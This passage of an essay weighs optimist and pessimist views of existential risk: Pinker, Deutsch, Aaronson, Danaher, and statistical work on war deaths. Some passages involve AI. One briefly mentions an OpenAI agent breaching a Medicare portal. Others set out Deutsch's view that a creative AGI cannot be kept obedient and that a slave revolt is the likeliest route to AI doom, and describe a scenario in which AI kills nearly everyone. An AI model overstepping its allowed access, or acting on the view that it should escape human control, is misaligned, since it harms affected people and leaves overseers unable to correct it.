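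Pinker has another reason for thinking the real numbers are low. In a comment that the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he says that people who fear AI build long chains of reasoning by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". This is a real hazard, because if an argument needs ten independent assumptions and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten hold is only 11%. But 11% is about the level of risk that worried the surveyed researchers, and there may be more than one route to the same disaster. To dismiss the danger, Pinker has to show that particular steps are very unlikely, not just that there are many of them.

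### When alarm does harm

Pinker thinks that people who favor taking precautions just in case, on the grounds that the worst outcome would be some wasted effort, badly underestimate the harm false alarms can do. Fear of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which turned out to be mythical, set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s. Fear that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons served to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. And the great powers refuse to promise that they won't use nuclear weapons first, partly because they want to keep the option of using them against other supposed existential threats, such as bioterrorism and cyberattacks.

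In all three cases the harm came from the remedy, which was to build, use or threaten to use weapons. If the Y2K alarm was false, it cost money. Scientists' warnings about the ozone layer led to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and Pinker himself counts the ozone hole among the global problems the world has dealt with. So false alarms are a strong argument against starting a war or building a universal surveillance system on speculative evidence, but a much weaker one against tracking asteroids or studying how a pandemic might start.

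How sure people should be before acting on a warning also depends on how much harm would follow if they ignored it and it were true. Suppose ignoring a true warning would do a thousand times as much harm as acting on a false one, and acting would prevent the disaster. Acting is then worthwhile if the warning has more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true. If the remedy is nearly as bad as the disaster, the warning would have to be almost certainly true, because the remedy does harm whether or not the danger is real.

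Pinker also objects that people have a "finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety". Climate change and nuclear war already need enormous effort, and he thinks a list of exotic dangers weakens the sense of urgency. People who can picture two scenarios equally well may treat them as equally likely, and then worry about science fiction as much as about a genuine hazard.

Critics of AI companies now make a similar argument. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) writes that AI is already doing harm and that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made matters worse. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Zack Korman (2026) cites an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal and argues that the real danger is mundane, and that the labs' fixation on a coming "machine god" is making it worse.

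Attention is limited, but whether one worry displaces another is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies. A government minister has only so many hours for all risks, whereas research on keeping AI agents inside their limits would help prevent both a hacked portal and something much worse. The objection is strongest as an argument for setting priorities, because people can imagine far more disasters than they can prepare for, but it doesn't show that the newer dangers should come last.

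Pinker considers fatalism the greatest danger, because people who decide that humanity is finished have no reason to give up fossil fuels or press governments about nuclear weapons. He cites polls in which 15% of people worldwide, and between a quarter and a third of Americans, expected the world to end in their lifetimes. In his 2019 reply, he adds that people who think all institutions are beyond reform may want to destroy them, or hand power to a strongman who promises to fix everything.

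His main evidence is a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century also agreed that the world's outlook was grim and that people should therefore focus on themselves and their loved ones.

For the survey, published in 2015, Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley questioned about 2,000 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. About half of the sample agreed with that statement, so the majority among the gloomier respondents may not be much higher. The statement also combines a forecast with a response, and anyone who expected a grim future would be inclined to agree with the forecast. Nearly 80% of the sample agreed with a more active statement, that people need to transform their worldview and way of life to create a better future, so many must have agreed with both. Randle and Eckersley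 questioned people only once, so the survey can't show that warnings made anyone give up.

Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in an experiment that tried 11 kinds of climate message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The message designed to provoke negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information the most, by about 12%. But none of the 11 persuaded people to do more of a tedious task that would have had trees planted, and several made them do less. People might react differently to a warning about extinction, though, because climate change is a familiar topic.

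Alarm has moved some people to act and disheartened others. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, says that Tsimerman was very worried that AI could kill everyone, though he also saw little future in the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. Torres likewise says that fear of catastrophe led to a career trying to prevent one. By contrast, Pinker quotes a teacher whose current events classes had brought on bouts of depression until *Enlightenment Now* made it possible to face the students again.

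We can't learn much about the general public from specialists who act on their fears, because people who found the subject paralyzing would never have become specialists. Telling people that they are doomed could plausibly make them fatalistic, but there is only weak evidence that telling them about a risk they could reduce has the same effect.

### Technology as protection

Pinker argues that technology has made the present uniquely safe in terms of natural catastrophes, and he rejects the idea that it has made this a uniquely dangerous time. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts threatened people long before there were machines, and our ancestors could do nothing about them. People can now track asteroids and could nudge one off course. Pinker writes that NASA has also "figured out" how to cool a supervolcano by pumping water into it and drawing off the heat.

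Torres points out that the volcano plan was a thought experiment. Nobody can carry it out today, and it might set off the eruption it was meant to prevent. Torres accepts that technology can protect people from some natural dangers, but adds that it may also create larger ones.

Technology can remove natural extinction risks and add new ones, and Pinker's own figures help show which effect is larger. He says that a typical mammal species lasts around a million years, or 10,000 centuries. If humans are typical, their natural risk of extinction is roughly 1 in 10,000 per century. Eliminating every natural threat would remove no more risk than that. If other technologies add a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century, they raise the total about tenfold. To call this a uniquely safe era for the species, Pinker would need to show that the man-made risk of extinction is below 1 in 10,000 per century, but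 he says himself that nobody can measure such probabilities.

His claim is more convincing for disasters short of extinction. Plagues, droughts and conquests destroyed many earlier civilizations, and better medicine, farming or defenses could have saved some of them. He concludes that it is a mistake to call ours the first civilization able to destroy itself. Torres calls this a straw man, because nobody denies that Rome and the Maya collapsed. The worry is that since 1945 people have been able to bring down every major society at once.

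### The problems Pinker calls unsolved

Pinker says that climate change and nuclear war are real threats and "nowhere near being solved", but he treats them as solvable. He suggests carbon pricing, clean energy and carbon capture to address climate change. To reduce the threat of nuclear war, he suggests taking missiles off alert and making verified cuts to arsenals, leading eventually to abolition. The world has already ended most atmospheric nuclear testing and survived Stalin and Mao having nuclear weapons. By his 2018 figures, it had cut nuclear arsenals by 85% and carbon dioxide emissions per dollar of GDP by 44%.

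The two percentages are less comforting than they look. Thousands of warheads remain, and if an economy doubles in size while its emissions per dollar fall by 44%, its total emissions rise by 12%. Pinker knows that warheads and emissions both have to fall to zero, and says this will take "enormous amounts of persuasion, pressure, and will".

Pinker had earlier been more relaxed about nuclear war. In *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2019) quotes a passage from Pinker's 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that lists a civilization-ending nuclear war among the things people "no longer have to worry about". Häggström says that the reasons for worry remained after the Cold War and were only less present in people's minds. He also argues that Pinker's 2018 chapter on existential threats contains errors that all point toward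 complacency. The charge of complacency fits the 2011 passage well but is less fair to the later essay, where Pinker puts nuclear war among the gravest problems that people face.

Ridley also takes some man-made dangers seriously. In *Viral* (2021), he and the molecular biologist Alina Chan examined the possibility that COVID-19 came from a laboratory accident.

In his 2019 reply, Pinker denied telling anyone to stop worrying. He wrote that progress that made everything better for everyone all the time "would be a miracle", and that how things turn out "depends entirely on what we do now". *Enlightenment Now* calls this attitude conditional optimism, meaning that people can solve a problem if they do what is needed. Torres also endorses conditional optimism, so the two disagree less about attitude than about which dangers deserve attention.

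In his *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts nearly all of Pinker's facts and policies but doesn't share his optimism. He asks what signs there are that anyone will meet the condition. He grants that believing in success may be useful, but says that this doesn't make success likely. Prisoners might be able to escape if all of them believed in the plan, but one who sees that the others don't believe in it has good reason to expect to die in prison.

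Aaronson also imagines a book published in 1923 about how greatly the lives of Europe's Jews had improved since their emancipation. The book could have argued that an absurd number of things would have to go wrong at once to undo the gains, which is what then happened. The example shows that someone can reason sensibly from a long, real improvement and still miss a catastrophe with political causes, though Aaronson chose it with hindsight, and most gloomy predictions made in 1923 were presumably wrong.

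He applies the same caution to nuclear war. A risk of 0.5% a year amounts to about a 33% chance of at least one war over 80 years. Cutting arsenals might make such a war less destructive without making it less likely.

### Artificial intelligence, then and now

Pinker put AI in a different category from nuclear war, and in 2018 he called the fear that it might annihilate humanity a modern version of the Y2K bug. He argued that one version of the fear confuses intelligence with a desire to dominate. The two go together in humans because of how humans evolved, but a designed machine needn't have that desire. In the other version, an AI destroys people while single-mindedly pursuing a goal they gave it. Pinker objected that this assumes engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and a machine clever enough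 to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what people had meant.

Aaronson finds these arguments hard to combine. If a machine's intelligence is separate from its goals, a very intelligent one could pursue goals that look insane to us. It might fully understand what its makers wanted and be indifferent to it. Pinker can answer that competent engineers would build in the right goals. The disagreement is about whether they know how to do that and could tell if they had failed. Aaronson adds that well-meaning people built nuclear weapons for reasons that seemed impeccable at the time. Even so, in 2018 he thought more ordinary dangers were much more urgent than AI.

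Pinker's older forecasts about AI are now mainly of historical interest. In his 2019 reply he called an AI that could displace humans "a sci-fi fantasy" and reported that many experts believed neural networks had "hit a wall". In the 2022 exchanges that Aaronson describes in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Pinker was more impressed by the blunders of the language model GPT-3 than by its abilities. In 2023 he doubted that such systems would improve exponentially.

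*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) goes through these predictions one by one. GPT-4 could do the simple sums that GPT-3 could not, and by 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Prophets of doom have a poor record, but skeptics have also often been wrong about what a technology would never do. Anyone who discounts warnings because past warnings failed should discount the skeptics' reassurances for the same reason.

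Pinker hasn't abandoned his conclusion. In *How the world left Steven Pinker behind*, McRedmond (2025) says he took pains to stress that the world isn't sliding back into the dark ages. In September 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) because he sees such debates as a spectator sport, but he stood by his view that most AI doom scenarios are "preposterous".

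He now argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow until it becomes omniscience. Any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. As he told Deutsch in their dialogue, even a brilliant machine would have to wait for the results of a clinical trial.

This is a good reason to doubt stories in which an AI becomes all-powerful overnight. It is less reassuring about an AI that is merely very capable, because a system can do great harm without knowing everything. Some important work also doesn't require experiments, such as the Navier–Stokes solution, which was a mathematical proof. Alexander says his argument requires only that each generation of models be more intelligent than the last until they eventually pass humans. He adds that the models best at one kind of intellectual task tend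 to be best at others, much as people's mental abilities are correlated.

Some of the forecasts can soon be checked. In his November essay, Pinker criticizes *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped write, and notes that its most likely year was about to begin. But in the version Pinker quotes, the AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, so a quiet 2027 would count against the scenario's timetable but would not test the worst part of the forecast.

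## The optimists' case from the growth of knowledge

If life expectancy began to fall everywhere tomorrow, Steven Pinker would have less reason for optimism, but David Deutsch would have as much as before. Deutsch is an Oxford physicist who helped to found the theory of quantum computing, and he doesn't argue from trends. Deutsch, in *The Principle of Optimism*, a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), argues from what the laws of physics allow:

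1. If the laws of nature permit a change in the physical world, only ignorance of how to make the change can stop people from making it.
2. Nothing fundamental limits what people can find out, whether about science or about morality and politics.
3. No prohibition in the laws of nature is necessarily an evil. People can't have prophecy, for example, but they can make progress without it.
4. Therefore all evils come from insufficient knowledge.

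Elsewhere in the book, Deutsch defends the claim about ignorance by imagining a disease that no law of nature makes incurable, but that nobody could ever cure, however much they knew. That permanent failure would be a regularity in nature, so scientists would have to count it as a law after all.

He concludes that a cure is possible for practically every disease, because a sick person is a physical object and no law of physics forbids turning that object into the same person in good health. He makes an exception for brain damage that destroys the knowledge making up the patient's personality.

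Deutsch calls optimism "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success". In his view, when people try to improve something and fail, it is because they didn't know enough, not because of fate or the limits of reason. In *Surviving the Cosmos*, a 2016 interview with Sam Harris, he said that civilization and the human species could survive, but that their survival was not guaranteed. He also condemns "blind optimism", carrying on as if one knew that nothing bad would happen.

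No failure could count against Deutsch's principle of optimism, because a believer can blame any failure on missing knowledge. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis has a similar weakness. Deutsch would answer that only scientific theories need to be testable, and that people can judge philosophical ones by how well they explain things and stand up to criticism. By that standard the principle is at least good advice, because people who blame a disaster on ignorance rather than fate have a reason to look for what they didn't know.

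### Why error is a reason for hope

Deutsch takes his theory of knowledge from the philosopher Karl Popper, a fallibilist, meaning he thought any belief might be mistaken, however well it had done so far. On this view, people gain knowledge by guessing at solutions to a problem and criticizing the guesses, rather than getting it directly from their senses. Deutsch told Harris that scientists don't discard the theory that survives this process, but they never need to adopt it.

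If every idea contains errors, people can improve every idea, and nobody is entitled to be certain that an obstacle is permanent. Fallibility can therefore support optimism, although it also means that people can be wrong about whether a reactor is safe. Progress then depends on how well a society finds its mistakes. In the dialogue that Walker hosted in 2023, Deutsch credited the Enlightenment with discovering what Popper called "traditions of criticism", customs that keep a society stable while allowing people to attack its ideas. Critics of democracy once made the seemingly conclusive argument that 51% of voters would tax the other 49% into starvation, but nothing like that happened.

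Deutsch thinks that problems are inevitable and soluble, and that each solution creates new problems to solve. Nuclear power, his favorite example of an unforeseeable solution, illustrates this. Nobody in 1900 would have guessed that the properties of the uranium atom could be used to produce plentiful electricity, and those same properties made the atomic bomb possible.

Deutsch's optimism depends on people remaining able to correct their errors. In an imagined dialogue in *The Beginning of Infinity*, his Socrates wonders whether the only moral imperative is not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes, with all other moral truths following from it. An existential catastrophe would violate that rule more completely than anything else. Extinction would remove everyone who might notice the mistake, and a tyranny that could not be overthrown would prevent people from correcting it. A lost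 civilization would be like the patient with brain damage, whom no doctor can restore because the necessary knowledge no longer exists.

Deutsch applies a milder version of the rule to ordinary life. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2022 that it is dangerous to subordinate everything to one long-term goal, because a person might discover that the goal was wrong only after 50 years, when it would be too late. It would be odd for someone with this view to treat existential risk as a minor concern.

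Deutsch's account of history isn't comforting either. He guesses that several societies, including ancient Athens and Renaissance Florence, developed a tradition of criticism and began to make rapid progress, but that every such episode except the present one soon ended. Those societies lived under the same laws of physics and had the same kind of minds as we do, so in principle they could have solved the problems that finished them.

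### "What's your p(doom)?"

Walker asked both men whether it makes sense to have a "p(doom)", a personal probability that AI will cause human extinction. Deutsch thinks the question is a trap. If you answer zero or one, you are saying that no evidence could change your mind. If you answer one in a million, the other person replies that this is far too high for human extinction, and that because the loss would be infinitely bad, you must do whatever they recommend. Deutsch objects that the number describes only your state of mind, which has nothing to do with what will happen.

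Deutsch's deeper objection is that the fate of civilization depends on ideas nobody has had yet. Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* that no society can predict its own future knowledge, because predicting a discovery in full would mean having already made it. On this view, nobody can know how likely a disaster is if its likelihood depends on what people will discover. Deutsch does accept probabilities for random physical processes. For example, a doctor in an area with many Brazilian immigrants can sensibly think it more likely that a patient has Zika, because chance partly determines which patient walks into which surgery.

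The trap works only because the questioner treats the loss as infinite. A one in a million chance of killing all 8.3 billion people amounts to 8,300 expected deaths. A government willing to spend $10 million to save a life would spend up to $83 billion to remove that risk, a large but finite sum. Counting future generations would raise the figure, perhaps enormously, but the difficulty would then come from how people value the future rather than from the probability.

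Pinker defended putting numbers on beliefs. He had been following a betting market on whether the president of Harvard would have to resign by the end of the year (she resigned on January 2), and he thought its price responded sensibly to events. He also cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that people who assign numbers to their forecasts and adjust them as news comes in regularly do better than pundits with big ideas. To estimate the chance of a terrorist attack, for example, these forecasters might start from the number of attacks in the past five years. Pinker thinks this habit stops people from judging a story likely because it is vivid.

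Deutsch replied that markets reward knowledge, not feelings. He once bought Apple shares when everyone expected the company to go bankrupt, because he thought he knew something they didn't. He added that if the pundits' explanations were any good, they would be rich and wouldn't be writing newspaper columns.

Tetlock's results count against the broadest version of Deutsch's argument. Whether a university president resigns depends on what reporters will uncover and what arguments her defenders will think of, and nobody can know either in advance. Careful forecasters still have an advantage on such questions, which they should not have if unforeseeable knowledge made probabilities meaningless.

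However, the same results give little support to anyone's p(doom). Tetlock could score forecasters because they answered many questions and he could wait to see what happened. Neither is possible with extinction. Pinker himself said that people in a state of "spectacular ignorance" may in effect be picking numbers at random. So the two optimists agree more about AI and extinction than their general disagreement suggests.

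Deutsch would rather discuss what would happen if somebody built a particular machine than compare numbers. That is a better way to learn about a danger, but dangers still have to be compared. A government dividing its money between asteroid tracking and pandemic defense has to decide which worries it more, and it relies on something very like a probability even if nobody writes one down. Deutsch also relies on such judgments. He said it was "very unlikely" that anyone would have had nuclear weapons by 1945 without the war, and when he began a sentence about the misuse of probability with "I probably think", Pinker was quick to point it out.

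### Rees, and the people Deutsch fears

In *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment*, Deutsch and Rees (2015) debated whether knowledge is enough. Deutsch held that all problems come from a lack of knowledge. Rees restated his pessimism about politics and his warnings of catastrophe. Audience members raised inequality, ethics and governance.

Deutsch can explain most of Rees's examples as a lack of knowledge. If governments neglect a danger that scientists understand, somebody doesn't yet know how to persuade them or design institutions that would take it seriously. This may be true, but calling political failure a kind of ignorance doesn't make it any quicker to fix, so Rees could accept Deutsch's principle and remain just as worried.

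Patel asked Deutsch about the economist Tyler Cowen's worry that destroying things keeps getting easier relative to building them. Deutsch answered that humanity has been getting safer throughout history, and that plagues that killed a third of the population could have killed everyone. He also objected to Bostrom's urn of inventions, because he thinks each good invention reduces the number of black balls (inventions that would destroy civilization) left in the urn. Vaccines would be an example, since a pathogen that might have ended an earlier civilization is less dangerous to one that can make vaccines quickly.

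He added that this isn't a law of nature and that the next ball could be black. Some inventions probably add black balls to the urn, as Nielsen's example of virus design suggests, so whether the urn gets safer depends on which effect is larger. Deutsch also said that all arguments that the next ball *will* be black are fallacious. He may be right, but to take precautions, people only need a good reason to think that it might be.

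In the same interview, Deutsch doubted that people could end civilization even if they tried. He thought that if someone "unleashed hell all over the world", there would be vast suffering, but the survivors would resolve never to let it happen again. The following year he sounded more worried. Pinker asked whether there could have been a history with vaccines and microchips but no weapons of mass destruction. Deutsch thought few such histories were possible, because nobody has worked out how to spread the Enlightenment to "bad actors". He said, "We will have to eventually, otherwise we're doomed."

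Deutsch believes that nuclear weapons held by Enlightenment countries have provided "decades of leeway", because a state that attacked America with biological weapons would expect a nuclear reply. But he also said that building a bomb now takes a much smaller share of a country's wealth than it did in 1944, and that the share will keep falling. The threat of retaliation also works poorly against people who don't mind dying or can't be identified.

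Deutsch's position is close to Bostrom's, since both think that civilization may not survive if technology keeps advancing and some people's motives stay the same. Bostrom considers much stronger policing and global governance, while Deutsch hopes to change what the dangerous people believe. Deutsch offers no reason to think that their beliefs will change within the decades he mentions.

### Soluble, but by when?

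Deutsch's full explanation of failure is that people "did not know enough, in time". The science journalist John Horgan (2025), in *The Infinite Optimism of David Deutsch*, complains that Deutsch's outlook is too easy to reduce to slogans. "Problems are soluble", for example, omits the condition that people must find the solution in time.

Deutsch is more careful in the book. He writes that there is always some way to get rid of an evil by a given deadline and with limited means, unless physics rules that out. This must be true, but physics may well rule it out when the deadline is short. He accepts that such cases exist in the short run but not in the long run, which humanity would never reach if it went extinct first.

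Asteroids are a good test because nobody doubts that physics permits deflecting one. Deutsch told Patel that an asteroid 10 kilometers across would once have meant the end of humanity, but now it "will just mean higher taxation". Later that year NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid and changed its orbit, the first time anyone had done so. That asteroid was about 160 meters across, and one 10 kilometers across would have roughly 240,000 times its volume. People might well learn to deflect one that large with several decades' warning, but they almost certainly couldn't with only six months', even though the problem would be just as soluble in Deutsch's sense.

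Deutsch illustrates his attitude with an old story about a condemned prisoner who wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. By then the horse might die, or the king might, or the horse might talk. The prisoner might also escape, learn a convincing trick or change the king's mind. Deutsch says the list is infinite and only one has to happen, even if each is unlikely.

But an infinite list of possible ways out can still add up to a small chance of escape. If the likeliest has a 1% chance of working and each one after it has half the chance of the one before, the chance that at least one works is below 2%. The prisoner's cleverest move is getting the year. He is right to keep looking for a way out, since he loses nothing by looking, but he probably won't escape.

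Deutsch also warns against confusing hard problems with problems that people are unlikely to solve. Mathematicians solve hard problems all the time, and President Kennedy chose the moon landing partly because it was hard. This is a fair point about problems where a late solution does little harm. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for over 350 years, and the delay hurt no one. Kennedy set a deadline of the end of the 1960s, which NASA met with five months to spare, but a first landing in 1971 would only have embarrassed the United States.

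When a danger could cause a catastrophe at any time, a solution has to arrive first. Suppose each has a constant chance of arriving in any given year, with an average wait of 20 years for the solution and 200 years for the catastrophe. The chance that the solution comes first is 1/20 divided by (1/20 + 1/200), or 10 in 11. Those are good odds for one problem, but Deutsch expects every solution to bring new problems, and the chance of solving ten such problems in a row in time is only about 39%.

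Now suppose that knowledge accumulates, so that each new solution comes twice as fast relative to its danger as the one before. The chance of winning every race, however many there are, is then about 82%. Deutsch would object to these numbers, which are made up, but the comparison shows that his optimism requires two things: people must be able to solve every problem, and their solutions must speed up more than the dangers do.

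Deutsch himself told Walker that the way universities now fund and promote scientists "absolutely" suppresses fundamental discoveries. Physicists and computer scientists had most of what they needed to invent quantum computing by the middle of the twentieth century, but nobody thought of it until the 1980s. He blames bad philosophy and a culture of small steps. If he is right, culture alone can delay a discovery by several decades. That is long enough for some dangers to arrive before we know how to stop them, though better institutions could shorten the delay.

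Deutsch accepts that the order of discoveries matters. Asked about experiments that make viruses more dangerous, he told Patel that researchers might need to learn how to make laboratories more secure first. He called this a problem of scheduling, which he considers part of any research, and was wary of a general halt. Scheduling is his most useful idea for getting soluble problems solved, but researchers can put safety first only if they recognize the danger before they reach it.

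### Universality and artificial intelligence

Deutsch's confidence about AI comes from an argument about universality. With the right program and enough memory, a universal computer can carry out any computation that a physical object can. Human brains are physical objects, so some program must be able to do everything a person can. Deutsch thinks people are already universal too, in that they can understand anything that can be understood. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would therefore be a person with the same range as other people, and we could in principle follow its thoughts.

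However, universality concerns what a machine can eventually do, not how fast it can do it. Deutsch pointed out that his washing machine contains a universal computer, and Pinker replied that nobody should try to play video games on it. A person with pencil and paper can do any calculation that a supercomputer can, but would take centuries to finish tomorrow's weather forecast. An AGI limited to thoughts that humans could also have might still outmaneuver everyone if it thought a thousand times faster.

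His own worry about AGI is unusual. He thinks a creative mind can't also be obedient, because nobody can say in advance which ideas or values it will have to revise to solve a problem. In his view, forcing an AGI to work for us would be slavery, and a slave revolt is the most plausible way for AI to bring about doom. He would give AGIs rights and an education and let them join society, which he says is the only known way to keep them from becoming immoral. If he is right about obedience, companies that hope to build general intelligence and keep it under control are attempting the impossible.

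For years Deutsch saw no sign that AGI was near. Clifford Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* summarizes a talk in which Deutsch said that progress in AI was not even progress toward AGI. But in September 2025, according to Telecom Live's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*, he spoke by video with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was on stage in Berlin. Altman asked whether a future model would change Deutsch's mind if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had reached the answer. Deutsch said it would.

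The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes Deutsch as saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", not about turning prompts into output. By this standard, the AI solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 would not show general intelligence, because mathematicians had posed the problem long before. But a machine that fails this test of personhood might still be dangerous, since a system that solves whatever problem someone gives it could help the bad actors Deutsch fears.

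The host of a more recent podcast, Audible's *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, was puzzled by Deutsch's belief that AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans, and asked him whether their values would converge with ours. Deutsch's ideas have persuaded some readers. One, who had believed for about a decade that AI was humanity's greatest threat, describes in *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* how his work changed their mind. The writer now thinks the usual case for AI risk rests on a mistaken philosophy of knowledge, prediction and personhood.

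Yet even if AGIs pose "no greater risk than humans", that risk could be catastrophic, since Deutsch thinks that some humans could doom civilization. Human populations also grow slowly, and each child takes years to bring up. But if someone could copy an AGI, one that turned out badly might have a million duplicates before anybody noticed.

### A more modest optimism

In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher offers a way to keep much of Deutsch's attitude without promising that solutions will arrive. He defines optimism as the view that good does or will prevail over bad, and techno-optimism as the view that technology plays a key role in this. The strongest form of techno-optimism is the view that good is certain to prevail by a wide margin and that technology is enough to ensure it. The weakest is the view that good may prevail by a small margin, with important but not decisive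 help from technology.

Any version of the optimists' case needs an account of the facts, a standard of value, a judgment that the facts are good by that standard, and evidence that technology is responsible. Danaher considers several objections, including that natural resources will run out and that people get used to improvements and stop enjoying them. He thinks the most serious is that nobody can predict future technology, so confidence in it is a kind of faith. He calls this objection to strong optimism about the future "in a sense, unassailable", and Deutsch's own argument that future knowledge is unpredictable supports it. Danaher adds that the objection is equally damaging to confident pessimism.

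In his modest version, he argues that it is reasonable to believe technology could help good prevail, and that whether it does depends partly on what people do together. He adds that people are more likely to act if they believe they can succeed, so they should cultivate that belief and act on it.

The claim about belief is the least secure. Danaher cites studies in which patients with HIV or breast cancer who believed they could influence their health tended to do better, perhaps because they felt less stress and took better care of themselves. But doing well may also make patients more hopeful, and a patient's habits are much easier to change than a civilization's. Belief can also discourage action. A government that is sure someone will stop the next pandemic may not pay for the laboratories needed to stop it. Danaher tries to avoid this by insisting that optimism must be accompanied by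 action.

Danaher's version fits existential risk better than the slogan that problems are soluble, because it makes success depend on what people do. But it is weak enough that someone who thought humanity had only a 5% chance of surviving could accept all four of its claims.

Danaher's remarks on institutions are more useful. He says that a society with a good future needs ways to generate ideas, select the good ones and turn them into working technology. At present markets select for profit, voters for popularity, scientists for results that hold up, and regulators for compliance with the rules. None selects specifically for ideas that will help good to prevail. They also do much of their selecting after an invention is in use, which is soon enough to withdraw a bad medicine but would be too late for a recipe for ruin.

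## Whether past survival and declining violence tell us about the worst case

In 1858 the historian Henry Thomas Buckle wrote that war was "steadily declining" and that even a hasty reader of European history could see it. Nearly forty years of peace had ended shortly before, and he wondered how much of that peace was due to better moral feelings. The following century was the most murderous in history. The statistician Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, tell this story in *The Decline of Violent Conflicts* because they think Steven Pinker has repeated Buckle's mistake.

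Much of Pinker's evidence about war comes from the "long peace", the historian John Gaddis's name for the absence of war between the great powers since 1945. Everyone in this dispute accepts that it happened, but they disagree about whether a huge war has become less likely or the world has been lucky. Wars are common enough to count, so if we can learn about the worst case of any risk from a good record, we should be able to do so for war.

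### Why an average can miss most of the harm

War deaths have a fat tail, so a few enormous wars account for much of the total. The median interstate war since 1823 killed about 7,900 people in battle and the Second World War killed 16.6 million, according to a standard dataset cited in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose that 999 wars in every 1,000 kill 10,000 people each and the other one kills 100 million. The true average is about 110,000 deaths per war. But a historian with accurate records of 200 wars has an 82% chance of having no record of the larger kind, and would then report an average of 10,000. That figure leaves out 91% of the expected deaths.

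The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson found in the 1940s that the death tolls of wars roughly follow a power law. On the curve that Clauset and colleagues show for the larger interstate wars, wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare, so each tenfold range of death tolls adds about three times as many expected deaths as the range below it. The curve must end somewhere, because a war can't kill more people than there are, but if it continued forever, the expected number of deaths would be infinite.

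### Two thousand years of wars

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) analyzes 565 conflicts that each killed more than 3,000 people, from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans in 60 AD to the war against Islamic State. It also includes a few mass killings by dictatorships, to match earlier work. Many of the death tolls are very uncertain, with estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China running from 8 million to 36 million. To check whether such errors drove the results, Cirillo and Taleb repeated the analysis on 100,000 resampled versions of the data. The tail of the distribution stayed about as fat in nearly all of them.

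The harder problem was to estimate an average when the tail looks infinite but has to stop at the size of the human population. They solved it with what they call a dual distribution:

1. They scaled each death toll to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion. The Second World War's 73 million deaths, soldiers and civilians together, become 228 million.
2. They stretched the scale so that its upper end moved from 7.2 billion to infinity. If Y is the scaled toll, H the world population and L the smallest toll included, the stretched value is L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L)). This barely affects any war that has happened: 228 million becomes about 231 million. But a war that killed 7.1 billion people would move to about 31 billion.
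3. They fitted a standard curve for extreme events to the stretched data, which no longer had an upper limit to interfere with the fit.
4. They converted the curve back to the original scale and calculated its average, which they call the shadow mean.

For wars with more than 145,000 deaths on the 2015 scale, the ordinary average is 17.7 million deaths and the shadow mean is 36.9 million. With other cutoffs, the shadow mean is 1.85 to 2.88 times the ordinary average, so the ordinary average understates expected deaths by 46% to 65%.

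Most of the missing deaths would come from wars worse than any on record. The deadliest conflict in the data, the wars around China's Three Kingdoms period, killed about 19% of the people then alive. The shadow mean depends on the curve keeping its shape beyond that point, which no observation can confirm. The shadow mean is a good reason to distrust the ordinary average, but I wouldn't treat 36.9 million as a measurement.

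Cirillo and Taleb also found that conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average, and that the gaps typically differed from that average by 114 years. Sixty or seventy years without such a conflict is therefore unremarkable. Since 1500, large conflicts have occurred much as random accidents would at a constant rate.

The post *No peace in our time?* objects that this comparison ignores population growth. Adjusting for population reduces Cirillo and Taleb's average gap between wars of that size from 93 years to 35. If the gaps are random, the chance of waiting at least sixty years then falls from 52% to 18%. An 18% chance doesn't prove that anything has changed, but it makes luck a less plausible explanation. The post claims only that Cirillo and Taleb failed to refute the long peace, not that the long peace is real.

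Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, also criticize Cirillo and Taleb for refusing to let other researchers examine their dataset, so nobody else can check the results. They add that fitting one model to two thousand years can hide a recent change. If a coin lands heads half the time for 500 flips and 30% of the time for the next 65, the whole sequence will still look much like that of a fair coin. Researchers have to compare wars before and after 1945 to find out whether something changed then.

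### Pinker's reply

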